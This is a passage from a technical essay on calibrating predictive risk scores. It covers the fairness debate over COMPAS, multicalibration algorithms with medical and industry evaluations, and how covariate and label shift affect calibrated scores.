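The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect in Broward County is unknown because nobody has a complete record of crimes that did not lead to an arrest. Obermeyer and colleagues, by contrast, could compare costs with blood tests. The distortion should also vary by offense. Drug arrests depend heavily on where police patrol, while a court knows about every defendant who misses a hearing, whatever their race. The rough calibration of COMPAS by race is therefore good evidence about rearrest but weaker evidence about crime.

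### Calibrated scores that carry little information

Giving every member of a group the group's average satisfies group calibration perfectly. In the Broward data, this would mean a score of 0.51 for every Black defendant and 0.39 for every white one, whether the person had no record or ten convictions. A court that detained everyone above 0.5 would detain all the Black defendants and none of the white ones, even though these scores are better calibrated by race than COMPAS's.

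A mortgage lender could use a calibrated score to hide deliberate discrimination. It could ignore applicants' files and score everyone in a neighborhood at the neighborhood's average chance of repaying, say 70%. If it requires 75%, it can then refuse them all, including those with a 90% chance, and defend the refusals by saying that the score is calibrated.

A calibration report should therefore also measure how well the scores distinguish people within each group. For COMPAS, this measure is another sign of a problem with Hispanic defendants' scores. Hispanic reoffenders were rated only about one point higher on average than Hispanic defendants who did not reoffend, while the difference for other defendants was at least two points.

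### Whether fairness requires calibration

The usual argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that otherwise, anyone using the scores has an incentive to treat people with equal scores differently by group. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* quotes the philosopher Robert Long, who compares using miscalibrated scores to setting the wrong thresholds. Women reoffend about as often as men whose COMPAS scores are two points lower, so detaining everyone rated 7 or above holds women to roughly the standard that a cutoff of 5 would set for men.

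Defenders of calibration also doubt that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, find one thought experiment very persuasive. In a version of it, people in two rooms hold biased coins, each marked with its true chance of heads, and a predictor says "heads" whenever that chance is above 50%. In the first room, 50 people have coins marked 60% and 50 have coins marked 40%. In the second, 20 have coins marked 60% and 80 have coins marked 40%. Among coins that land tails, the predictor is wrong about 40% in the first room and 14% in the second, even though it applies the same rule to every coin and uses all the available information.

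The consequences of an error also matter. Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, argues that calibration mainly concerns what a decision-maker should believe, not what they should do. Suppose a higher-risk rating adds a year to a sentence. By Chouldechova's formula, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 2.6 months more than their white counterparts, because their false positive rate is 21 percentage points higher. If a high rating brings help with housing or drug treatment, as it is meant to with some tools, a false positive may benefit the defendant.

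Reducing the gap in error rates also harms some people. With calibrated scores, equalizing false positive and false negative rates generally requires different thresholds for different groups. A court might have to detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants who are more likely to reoffend than they are, or accept more crime, much of which could occur in the defendants' own neighborhoods.

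Loi and Heitz conclude that fairness requires calibration in some uses but not in others. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which involves making members of a socially important group worse off. In their first case, a recommendation system gives scores that mean different things for different groups, which leaves one group worse off. In their second, the same statistical failure does not amount to discrimination. This could happen if a hospital knew that its scores for women were 10 points too high and raised the threshold for women by 10 points, leaving every decision as it should be.

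This seems the most sensible position, although miscalibration still needs a strong justification. A score that is wrong for a known group will mislead any user who does not know about the error, whereas unequal false positive rates may result only from different base rates. Past injustice may have caused those base rates, which is a reason to ask what the score is for and whom its errors harm, but it does not justify misstating the risk.

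Lily Hu's *Does calibration mean what they say it means* raises a more basic objection to the idea that calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone. People belong to many groups at once. COMPAS scores are roughly calibrated by race but too high for women, so calibration by race does not tell a judge what a Black woman's score means. No real model is calibrated in every possible group, so anyone who relies on calibration within particular groups has to justify choosing those groups. Hu makes the same objection to other statistical tests of fairness, so her argument does not favor equalizing error rates instead.

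## Multicalibration: many overlapping groups at once

Separate correction curves stop working when groups overlap, because one patient can get several scores. Multicalibration gives each patient a single score and requires the scores to be approximately calibrated in every group of a large collection, however much the groups overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration and an algorithm that achieves it by correcting the scores for one group at a time.

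### The definition and a cheaper substitute

Take a collection C of groups and a tolerance α. A model is α-multicalibrated on C if, for every group S in C and every score v,

v − α ≤ average chance of the outcome among members of S with score v ≤ v + α.

The definition exempts up to a share α of each group, because some scores will have too few group members to estimate an outcome rate. With a tolerance of 0.05, between 25% and 35% of the women with a score of 0.30 must have the outcome. The same range applies to people over 80 with that score, and to women over 80 if C includes them.

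C can contain every group that a simple rule can pick out from the recorded features, such as any combination of four attributes. This helps with the mortgage lender that gave everyone in a poor community the same low score. If a simple rule about income and savings picks out the creditworthy members, multicalibration requires their scores to match their own repayment rate. But if the lender records only where people live, no rule can pick them out and multicalibration does not protect them.

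Multicalibration allows error rates to differ between groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts genetic disorders. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so accurate scores may well produce more false alarms among Ashkenazi customers. Multicalibration would still prevent the company from relying on ancestry alone if other features separate high-risk from low-risk customers within each population.

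Multiaccuracy is a weaker property that only requires each group's average score to be close to its average outcome. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, write the two conditions side by side, with c(X) equal to 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else:

multiaccuracy: E[c(X) × (Y − f(X))] ≈ 0

multicalibration: E[c(X) × (Y − v) | f(X) = v] ≈ 0 for every score v

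Suppose everyone in a group has a 50% chance of the outcome, and a model gives half of them a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0. The average score is 0.5, so the model is multiaccurate for this group even though every score is wrong by 0.5.

Multiaccuracy is popular because it is easy to achieve. An ordinary regression is multiaccurate if it has one input for membership in each group and minimizes squared loss or log loss. At the minimum, no change in a group's weight can lower the loss, which is only possible if outcome minus score averages zero in that group. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) report in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* that the benefits for subgroups persisted in a new population.

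Gopalan and colleagues also define properties of intermediate strength. The simplest adds the condition

E[c(X) × f(X) × (Y − f(X))] ≈ 0,

which gives more weight to errors at high scores. In the earlier late-payment example, half of group B had a score of 0.39 and a default rate of 0.30, while the other half had a score of 0.11 and a default rate of 0.20. The errors cancel under multiaccuracy. Under the new condition they do not, since 0.5 × 0.39 × (−0.09) + 0.5 × 0.11 × 0.09 is about −0.013. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this one extra condition prevents overconfidence within groups. The savings are greatest for models that choose among many classes, where the data needed for full multicalibration can grow exponentially with the number of classes.

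### Correcting one cell at a time

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from the trained model's scores. (Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start everyone at 0.5, but any scores will do.)
2. Divide the range of scores into narrow bins. The members of one group whose scores fall in one bin form a cell.
3. In each cell that is large enough, compare the average outcome with the average score.
4. If they differ by more than α, add the difference to every score in the cell, and cut off any result below 0 or above 1.
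5. Form the cells again from the new scores, and repeat until no cell needs correcting.

At the end, everyone in a bin gets the bin's average score. The same procedure achieves multiaccuracy when the cells are whole groups.

A single correction curve had moved the scores of the 1,000 loan applicants to 0.31. With a tolerance of 0.005, the cell containing all of them passes because their default rate is also 0.31. The 100 members of group B have a default rate of 0.22, so the algorithm lowers their scores by 0.09 to 0.22. The 900 members of group A have a rate of 0.32, so it raises their scores by 0.01 to 0.32. Every cell now passes. With a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm would have corrected B's scores and left A's unchanged.

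Separate maps would have worked just as well here, because nobody belongs to both A and B. When groups overlap, correcting the scores for one group can miscalibrate them for another. Suppose C contains four groups (women, men, the young and the old), the four combinations of age and sex are equally common, and everyone starts with a score of 0.30.

| | True rate | Start | After correcting by sex | After correcting by age |
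|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Older women | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Young men | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Older men | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The score for older women was initially correct. Correcting the average for all women made it too low, and the correction by age restored it. By then women and men had different scores, so the cell of older people with a score of 0.20 contained only older women.

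This doesn't always work. In the earlier example where the scores for all four combinations were off by 0.10, the averages were right for women, men, the young and the old, so the algorithm would change nothing. For the algorithm to correct these errors, C has to include the intersections.

### Why the algorithm stops

Even if one correction undoes another, the algorithm cannot return to an earlier set of predictions, because every correction lowers the squared error for the population as a whole.

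Let p be a person's true chance of the outcome, f their score, and d the average of p − f in the cell. Adding d to the score changes the squared error from (p − f)² to (p − f − d)², which is a fall of

2d(p − f) − d².

Since p − f averages d in the cell, the fall averages 2d² − d² = d². If the cell contains a share m of the population, the squared error for everyone falls by m × d². The algorithm only corrects cells with a share of at least γ and a gap larger than α, so each correction lowers the squared error by at least γα². The squared error is at most 1 at the start and can never fall below 0, so there can be at most

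1 ÷ (γα²)

corrections. Cutting off scores at 0 and 1 only brings them closer to the true chances, so it does not affect the argument.

In the loan example, correcting B lowers the squared error by 0.1 × 0.09² = 0.00081, and correcting A lowers it by 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.00009. The total, 0.0009, equals the grouping loss that no single correction curve could remove.

With a tolerance of 0.05 and cells of at least 1% of the population, the limit is 40,000 corrections. The limit shrinks in proportion to the model's excess risk, which is the squared distance between its scores and the true chances, so a model that is already fairly good will need far fewer. With an excess risk of 0.01, it needs at most 400.

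Here γ is the size of the smallest cell. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead let γ be the size of the smallest group, and skip any cell that contains less than a fraction αλ of its group, where λ is the width of a bin. The smallest remaining cell is then a fraction αλγ of the population, so their limit is proportional to 1/(α³λγ).

By the same argument, multicalibration need not reduce accuracy, because each correction makes the scores more accurate on average. The final averaging within bins can reduce accuracy slightly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the squared error ends up less than 6α above the original model's. This bound is much less reassuring than the step-by-step argument, because with α = 0.05 it allows an increase of 0.3, more than the 0.25 Brier score of a model that gives everyone 0.5.

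### How much data it takes

The proof assumes that the algorithm has access to the true rate in each cell, but in practice it has to estimate the rate from a sample. In a perfectly calibrated cell of 50 people with scores of 0.30, the observed rate will differ from 0.30 by more than 0.05 over 40% of the time. An algorithm with a tolerance of 0.05 would then change scores that were already right. With 1,000 people in the cell, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time.

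Having many groups is surprisingly cheap. For multiaccuracy, the number of labelled cases needed is roughly proportional to

log(number of groups) ÷ (α² × share of the smallest group).

Going from 100 groups to 10,000 therefore at most doubles the data required. Small groups and tight tolerances cost much more.

Multicalibration needs more data because the cells are not fixed in advance. After the first correction, both the scores and the cells that the algorithm checks next depend on chance patterns in the sample, so the same sample will make the corrections look better than they are. Drawing a fresh sample for every correction would solve this but use an enormous amount of data.

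Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reuse one sample but limit how much the algorithm learns from it. The algorithm submits a cell's average score and gets an estimate of the true rate only if the score is clearly wrong. The estimate includes random noise, a technique from differential privacy, which was developed for publishing statistics without revealing facts about individuals. If the bins are about as wide as the tolerance, the amount of data that guarantees success is roughly proportional to

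log(number of groups) ÷ (α^5.5 × share of the smallest group^1.5).

Halving the tolerance multiplies the worst-case bound on sample size by about 45, compared with 4 for multiaccuracy. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

The method also needs correct labels, but *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) extends it to incomplete ones, such as a list of confirmed cases plus a sample of people whose status nobody recorded. The amount of data needed to estimate the worst error still grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

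Computing time is a bigger obstacle to using many groups, because the algorithm checks them one by one. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that finding a miscalibrated group is about as hard as the standard machine learning problem of finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance. That problem has no quick solution in the worst case, but ordinary learning algorithms often solve it well in practice, so they can also be used to search for miscalibrated groups.

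### Two tests on patients

Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, adapted the algorithm to two risk formulas that doctors already use. The Pooled Cohort Equations predict heart attacks and strokes, and FRAX predicts fractures. The data came from the Israeli health organization Clalit and covered 1,021,041 patients for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 1,116,324 for FRAX. The researchers defined subgroups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

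Both formulas were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many subgroups. Barda and colleagues measured calibration-in-the-large, the gap between average score and average outcome, in each subgroup. The correction reduced the variance of this measure across subgroups by 98.8% for the heart formula and 94.3% for the fracture formula. The standard deviation, which is in the measure's original units, fell by about 89% and 76%.

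According to the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, the researchers fitted the corrections on 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%, so overfitting does not explain the improvement. But the conditions were unusually favorable. Every subgroup had at least 5,000 members, and both formulas came from other populations, so ordinary training had not calibrated them for these groups. Calibration-in-the-large also ignores errors that cancel within a subgroup, so the two percentages are evidence of multiaccuracy rather than multicalibration.

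Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, tested whether correcting for one attribute at a time is enough. They trained models to predict which emergency patients a hospital would admit, using 160,016 visits to an adult hospital in Boston and 22,222 to a children's hospital. They then applied multicalibration, once with groups defined by race, ethnicity or gender separately and once with the intersections of those groups, such as Asian men. They repeated everything on 100 random splits of the data into training and test halves. The table gives the average ECE across the intersectional groups.

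| | No correction | Single attributes | Intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult hospital | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Children's hospital | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |

At the adult hospital, correcting for intersections cut the error by 22.3%, compared with 11.3% for single attributes. At the children's hospital, the reductions were 28.3% and 22.6%. The models remained about as good at telling patients apart. The choice of groups matters, as the example with age and sex suggests, but correcting for single attributes provided about half of the benefit at the adult hospital and most of it at the children's hospital.

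Most of the error remained, however. The ECE for Black women at the adult hospital was 0.089 after the correction for intersections and 0.102 after the correction for single attributes, while the tolerance was 0.01. Chance can't explain an error that large, because Black patients accounted for about 42,000 visits. But chance may explain much of the remaining ECE of 0.097 for Native American men, who made up about 0.1% of visits, or roughly 80 in each test sample.

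The settings may partly explain this. The algorithm corrected any cell with at least 0.1% of the sample, which is about 80 visits when the sample is half of the adult data. In a perfectly calibrated cell of that size with scores of 0.30, the observed rate would fall outside a tolerance of 0.01 about nine times in ten by chance. Many of the corrections in small cells were therefore probably responses to noise.

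### Boosted trees instead of a list of groups

Tax and colleagues designed MCGrad for engineers who do not want to list groups. The engineer chooses features, such as age and country, and the method automatically searches for miscalibrated groups.

MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard technique that builds a series of small trees, each reducing the errors left by the ones before it. The trees take the chosen features and the model's current score as inputs and output corrections to the logit of that score. Like a cell in the original algorithm, a leaf can combine a group with a range of scores, such as everyone aged 18 to 25 in Brazil with a score between 0.2 and 0.3.

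Correcting the scores moves people into different cells, so one round of trees is not enough. MCGrad trains a new set of trees with the corrected scores as an input and repeats this until the log loss on held-out data stops falling. It ran at most 35 rounds on any benchmark dataset. The multicalibration error more than doubled on six of the 11 datasets when training stopped after one round.

The held-out data also protect against overfitting. If even the first round increases the log loss on them, MCGrad leaves the original model unchanged. As another safeguard, MCGrad requires the sum of score × (1 − score) in each leaf to be at least 20. That takes 80 people if their scores are 0.5, but about 2,000 if their scores are 0.01. Without such a rule, a tree could isolate a few hundred people with low scores, none of whom happened to have the outcome, and push their scores almost to zero.

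Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with other methods on 11 datasets of 11,079 to 3.2 million cases, always using logistic regression as the original model. They measured multicalibration error (MCE), the largest standardized error in any group. One version of the test used a very large set of automatically generated groups, and the other used the short lists of groups from the benchmark by Hansen and colleagues.

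| Average reduction in MCE | Generated groups | Listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Jin and colleagues' method | 11.9% | 51% |
| Original algorithm (HKRR) | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |

The methods that require a list of groups did much better on the listed groups than on the others. The 56.1% therefore reflects how well MCGrad protects unlisted groups. On the listed groups, MCGrad led Jin and colleagues' method by only three percentage points, but it had only the features, not the list.

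MCGrad also scores cases much faster when there are many groups. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per case, compared with about 1,300 for Jin and colleagues' method and 5,000 for HKRR.

Meta then tested MCGrad on 27 models already in use, all boosted trees with Platt scaling. In live comparisons, MCGrad performed significantly better on 24 of them, and Meta adopted it for those models. These results are only indirect evidence about calibration within groups, because each comparison used the metric that model was meant to improve.

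The comparison with Platt scaling was also uneven. The precision-recall score, which measures how well a model ranks true cases above the rest, improved on the same number of models, 24 of 27. Platt scaling normally leaves the ranking unchanged, so it could not have produced these gains. MCGrad uses the features again, so it can pick up patterns that the original model missed. On one model it raised the precision-recall score by 33% but lowered the Brier score by less than 0.5%. At least part of its advantage therefore came from better prediction rather than better calibration.

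On another Meta platform, MCGrad reduced the ECE of 86% of 120 models, with a median reduction of 54%. In the worst tenth of cases, ECE rose by at least 7.6%. Tax and colleagues looked into some of the failures and traced most of those to engineers' mistakes, such as training and test data that clearly came from different populations.

They have not yet tried MCGrad on images or text, where no column identifies a group like "photographs from one hospital". *Clustered Calibration* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2025) proposes a method that can handle such data. It clusters cases by the features the model has learned, fits a correction map in each cluster, and pulls each map towards a shared one so that the maps for small clusters do not overfit. In log loss and Brier score, it matched or improved on good methods that use a single map for all cases, with the most consistent gains on tabular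 data. Unlike multicalibration, it offers no guarantee for any particular group.

### Why two benchmarks point different ways

Tax and colleagues say their results contradict those of Hansen and colleagues, who found that isotonic regression is often as good as multicalibration and that ordinary training often makes both unnecessary. The two studies share five datasets and use the same listed groups, but most of the disagreement comes from other differences in what they tested.

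Tax and colleagues always started from logistic regression, which cannot learn that a feature matters more for some people than for others unless someone adds that combination as an input. Boosted trees can learn this, so they have plenty to correct in its predictions. Hansen and colleagues also tested neural networks and random forests, which can learn such patterns during training. But logistic regression was already well calibrated on several of their datasets, so the type of model is only part of the explanation.

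The amount of data matters at least as much. Hansen and colleagues' largest tabular dataset had 196,000 cases, while six of Tax and colleagues' had between 616,000 and 3.2 million. MCGrad's biggest improvement, 93%, came on one of the two largest datasets. The two studies nearly agree on two of the smallest datasets, which both used and where MCGrad reduced the error by only 2.8% (medical visits) and 4% (credit defaults).

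The measures exaggerate this difference. Hansen and colleagues reported the size of the worst group's error, whereas MCE measures the strength of the evidence for an error, which grows with the amount of data. If every score is 0.3, an ECCE of 0.005 is about 1σ among 11,000 people and about 20σ among 3.2 million. Removing that error would barely change the smaller dataset's MCE but would greatly reduce the larger one's, although the scores were equally wrong in both. On the medical visits data, the MCE was 3.9 before any correction, about what chance would produce in 1,000 perfectly calibrated groups, so there may have been nothing to correct.

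The number of groups explains why HKRR did so badly, but not why isotonic regression did. Even on the listed groups, isotonic regression reduced the MCE by only 16%, compared with 54% for MCGrad. With a simple model and hundreds of thousands of cases, multicalibration clearly corrects errors that a single map cannot. Hansen and colleagues' advice to try isotonic regression first still looks right for a flexible model and a table of 30,000 cases.

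### Correcting an error without knowing its cause

All of these methods change a score because it differs from the observed rate, whatever the cause. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, call this reflexive recalibration and argue that investigators should look for the cause before they adjust anything.

Suppose hospital A develops a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery, and hospital B finds it miscalibrated because B's pathologists grade tumors differently. If B's grading is unusual, a version recalibrated at B would be worse than the original at most other hospitals. If B is about to adopt A's grading, the recalibrated version will soon be worse at B too. B cannot determine which version to use from the outcome data alone.

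Knowing the cause can also spare other hospitals from collecting their own data. For example, one prostate cancer model was built from a research trial in which staff asked every participant about family history. Ordinary clinics tend to record a relative's cancer only if it was serious, such as when the relative died of it. A recorded family history therefore indicates a higher risk in a clinic than it did in the trial, and any clinic can adjust for this without collecting data of its own. Many hospitals could not collect enough data anyway. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of these units have fewer than five beds.

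Swaminathan and colleagues discuss models that move to new settings, but their objection applies more strongly to multicalibration, which can make hundreds of corrections that no one reviews. Suppose recent immigrants have fewer recorded fractures than their scores predict. Lowering their scores is right if they really break fewer bones, but it would hide a real risk if the records are missing fractures treated abroad. The algorithm would lower the scores in both cases. Multicalibrating the health-cost scores that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would likewise have reproduced the lower spending on Black patients more precisely.

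Much of the medical literature takes the opposite view. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Coronary Heart Disease Risk*, a review of models for people with diabetes, argues that local recalibration "should be the rule, not the exception" because treatments and patients change. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* adds that when a model ranks patients well, simple recalibration often works about as well as re-estimating the whole model and requires fitting fewer parameters. *Learning from drops*, a review of cancer blood tests, recommends matching the size of the update to the kind of error and the amount of data. These are good reasons to recalibrate, but they don't show that we can safely skip looking for the cause of the miscalibration.

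The best reply is that patients can't always wait for an explanation. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a model whose scores are 20 times too low, so a patient with a 40% risk of a heart attack is told the risk is 2% and goes without preventive treatment. Leaving such a model uncorrected for months while researchers look for the cause would be indefensible. Swaminathan and colleagues also accept that a hospital may lack the expertise and data to find the cause, and they don't oppose recalibration itself.

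Automatic correction can fail even when the outcomes are reliable. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested recalibration on models that predict ad clicks. Recalibrating on recent data increased the ECE in 16 of 48 cases. In some of these cases, the scores had been too low during the recent period but were too high on the test day, so the correction raised scores that were already too high.

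It makes sense to correct large, well-measured errors promptly and treat each correction as provisional until someone has explained it. For the biggest corrections, a reviewer should check whether the outcome means the same thing in the affected group as elsewhere, and whether a change in practice is about to make the correction obsolete. This is fairly easy with the original algorithm, because each correction applies to one group and one range of scores. MCGrad's default settings allow up to 470 leaves per round, so a reviewer would have to compare each group's scores before and after correction.

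## What each kind of distribution shift does to a calibrated score

The calculations so far have compared scores with outcomes in the source population, which supplied the calibration set. The target population is the one someone later applies the model to, such as another hospital's patients or the same hospital's patients two years later. The user normally has the features of the target cases but not their outcomes, which the model is meant to predict. Whether source data can repair the scores depends on what has changed between the two populations.

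| Shift | What stays the same | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The chance of the outcome given the features | The mix of features | A lender opens a branch in a younger city |
| Label shift | The features typical of each outcome | The base rate | A disease with familiar symptoms spreads |
| Concept shift | Possibly the mix of features, possibly nothing | The chance of the outcome given the features | A new drug halves deaths among patients with the same test results |

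### Covariate shift

Write P_s for probabilities in the source population and P_t for those in the target. Covariate shift means that

P_t(Y = 1 | X) = P_s(Y = 1 | X), but P_t(X) ≠ P_s(X).

A model that gives everyone their true chance of the outcome stays calibrated when the mix of people changes, because each person with a score of 0.3 still has a 30% chance. But a model can be calibrated without giving true chances. One that gives everyone the base rate, for example, becomes miscalibrated when the base rate changes. Most recalibrated models fall between these extremes.

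The 1,000 loan applicants are an example. After recalibration they all had a score of 0.31, which was right on average for a mix of 90% group A (32% of whom default) and 10% group B (22%). Suppose that at a new branch, half the applicants with this score belong to B. Nobody's chance of default has changed, but the default rate at a score of 0.31 is now

0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.27,

so the score is 0.04 too high. The rate moves by the change in A's share multiplied by the gap between the groups, here −0.4 × 0.10. That gap barely registered in the source population's Brier score, yet it determines how much harm a change of mix can do. Separate scores of 0.32 for A and 0.22 for B would still have been correct.

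A change of mix can also be harmless. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that the outcome rate at each score carries over to the target exactly when the average true chance among people with that score stays the same. In their example, the score and the true chance both depend only on how far a measurement lies from zero, and the average measurement moves from −0.5 to 0.5. The shift in effect replaces people with others whose measurements have the opposite sign but who have the same score and true chance, so the calibration error does not change.

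A user who cannot predict the new mix needs a stronger guarantee. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves that the outcome rate at each score stays the same under every change in the mix of kinds of people already present in the source only if the score keeps all the information the features contain about the outcome. People with equal scores must then have the same true chance of the outcome. Recalibrating with a strictly increasing map cannot give a score this property.

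### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, source cases can stand in for target cases if the analyst counts them in the right proportions. Each case gets a weight equal to how much more common its features are in the target than in the source:

w(x) = P_t(x) ÷ P_s(x).

For any recalibration map g and any loss, the average loss in the target then equals a weighted average in the source:

E_t[loss(g(S), Y)] = E_s[w(X) × loss(g(S), Y)].

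The two sides are equal by substitution. The left side sums the loss over every combination of features x and outcome y, multiplied by P_t(x) × P_t(y | x). Under covariate shift, P_t(y | x) equals P_s(y | x), and P_t(x) is w(x) × P_s(x) by definition, which gives the right side. Afrin and Shihab (2026) conclude in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that, in practice, minimizing the weighted loss on source data finds the best map for the target. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) applies this to isotonic regression.

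For the loan applicants, the weights are 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, for members of A and 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 for members of B. The 900 members of A now count as 500 people, as do the 100 members of B, and the weighted default rate is 0.27. Weighting by the score alone would not have changed the default rate, because everyone here has the same score and so would have received the same weight.

The identity is exact, but it can fail in practice in several ways. If the source contains no members of B, their weight would be infinite, and the lender has no record of how people like them repay. Methods therefore assume a limit on the weights, as *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) does.

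The analyst also has to estimate the weights. A common approach is to mix equal numbers of source and target cases and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a case a probability c of coming from the target, the weight is c ÷ (1 − c). According to *Mandoline* (2021), this kind of estimation is difficult with high-dimensional data, where it is hard to find a suitable type of model.

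Even correct weights can leave too little data. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² ÷ Σ w².

The weighted estimate for the loan applicants is about as reliable as one from 360 people instead of 1,000. Its reliability now depends mostly on the 100 members of B.

The loss of effective sample size grows quickly with the number of features. In *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) consider d independent, normally distributed features, each with a target mean λ standard deviations from its source mean. The effective share of the sample is then e^(−dλ²). With a shift of half a standard deviation, a million source cases have an effective sample size of about 82,000 if there are 10 features, but only about 45 if there are 40. In their simulations, the outcome depended on one feature, but decision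 trees trained on a million cases with the true weights still got worse as irrelevant features were added to the weighting.

Their remedy is to select the features that help predict the outcome and compute the weights from those alone. On ten real datasets, this consistently beat weighting by every feature, and often beat even the true weights. But if a feature that matters is dropped, the chance of the outcome given the remaining features may differ between the two populations, and the identity then fails.

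### Label shift

Label shift means that

P_t(X | Y) = P_s(X | Y), but P_t(Y) ≠ P_s(Y).

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, give the example of an outbreak in which the disease causes the same symptoms as before, but a person with those symptoms is now more likely to have it. The chance given the features changes even when only the base rate does, though according to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) it seems sensible at first glance to assume that it stays fixed. So even a model that gave everyone their true chance in the source needs correcting here.

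The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let π be a population's base rate. Among people with score s, the odds of the outcome are

P(Y = 1 | s) ÷ P(Y = 0 | s) = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [P(s | Y = 1) ÷ P(s | Y = 0)].

The last factor is the same in both populations, because the score depends only on the features. Dividing the target's equation by the source's leaves

new odds = old odds × (target base-rate odds ÷ source base-rate odds).

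Suppose the base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The base-rate odds fall from 1 to 0.25, so the odds for every score also fall to a quarter of what they were. A score of 0.8 has odds of 4, which become 1, so the corrected score is 0.5. The original score overstates the risk for these people by 30 percentage points.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) show in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* that the formula also holds for bins of scores. The starting scores therefore need to be calibrated in the source, but they don't have to be the true chances. On the logit scale, the correction adds the same number to every case, here log 0.25, or about −1.4.

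The correction can magnify small errors in the original scores. If the base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.01, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.50 but a score of 0.98 becomes 0.33, so a one-point error grows to 17 points. The correction also cannot change a score of exactly 0, which isotonic regression sometimes produces, because it multiplies the odds and zero odds stay zero. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) describes the same problem in classifiers that first narrow down the possible answers. If they eliminate the right answer at that stage, correcting for the base rate cannot restore it.

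### Estimating the new base rate without labels

If only the base rate has changed, the scores of target cases reveal the new one. Suppose half a hospital's patients have a score of 0.8 and half a score of 0.2, and both scores are calibrated, so the base rate is 0.5. Of the patients who have the disease, 80% have the higher score, compared with 20% of those who don't. These two figures carry over to the target under label shift. If 32% of the target's patients have the higher score, then

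0.32 = π × 0.8 + (1 − π) × 0.2,

and solving for π gives a base rate of 0.2.

Saerens and others published a different method in 2002, which uses the scores themselves:

1. Start by assuming that the target has the source's base rate.
2. Correct every target case's score for the assumed base rate.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new assumption.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answer stops changing.

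In the hospital example, the estimate goes from 0.5 to 0.39, 0.32 and 0.28, and eventually settles at 0.2. This procedure is an instance of expectation maximization (EM), a general technique for fitting models with missing data. Alexandari and colleagues prove that it always converges to the base rate with the highest likelihood, not just to a local optimum. In their tests on photographs and retinal scans, it generally did at least as well as newer methods, provided they first calibrated the scores with a method that can shift them as well as stretch them.

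According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), the model must be fully calibrated in the source and reasonably accurate for EM to converge to the true base rate. Accuracy matters because, in the extreme case where every patient has a score of 0.5, the target's scores would be the same whatever its base rate.

### One set of scores, two possible repairs

The estimate of 0.2 depends on the assumption of label shift, but covariate shift could have produced the same scores. The second hospital may treat fewer high-risk patients, while the chance for a patient with given features is unchanged. In that case, if the scores are true chances, they need no correction, and the base rate is the average score, 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2, or about 0.39.

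| | If covariate shift | If label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate in the target | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Correct score for patients scored 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Correct score for patients scored 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The hospital's unlabelled data fit both columns perfectly. Using the wrong repair could be worse than using none.

Knowing the new base rate would rule out the first column but would not determine how to correct the scores. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, considers banks that have an estimate of the share of their current borrowers who will default, but not of which ones. Many different maps make the average score match such an estimate. With a base rate of 0.2, the hospital could use the label shift correction and get 0.50 and 0.06, or it could multiply both scores by 0.51 and get 0.41 and 0.10. Both pairs average 0.2, so choosing between them requires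 an assumption about what kind of shift has occurred. Multiplying can also push scores above 1 when the base rate rises.

### Concept shift

Concept shift means that

P_t(Y = 1 | X) ≠ P_s(Y = 1 | X).

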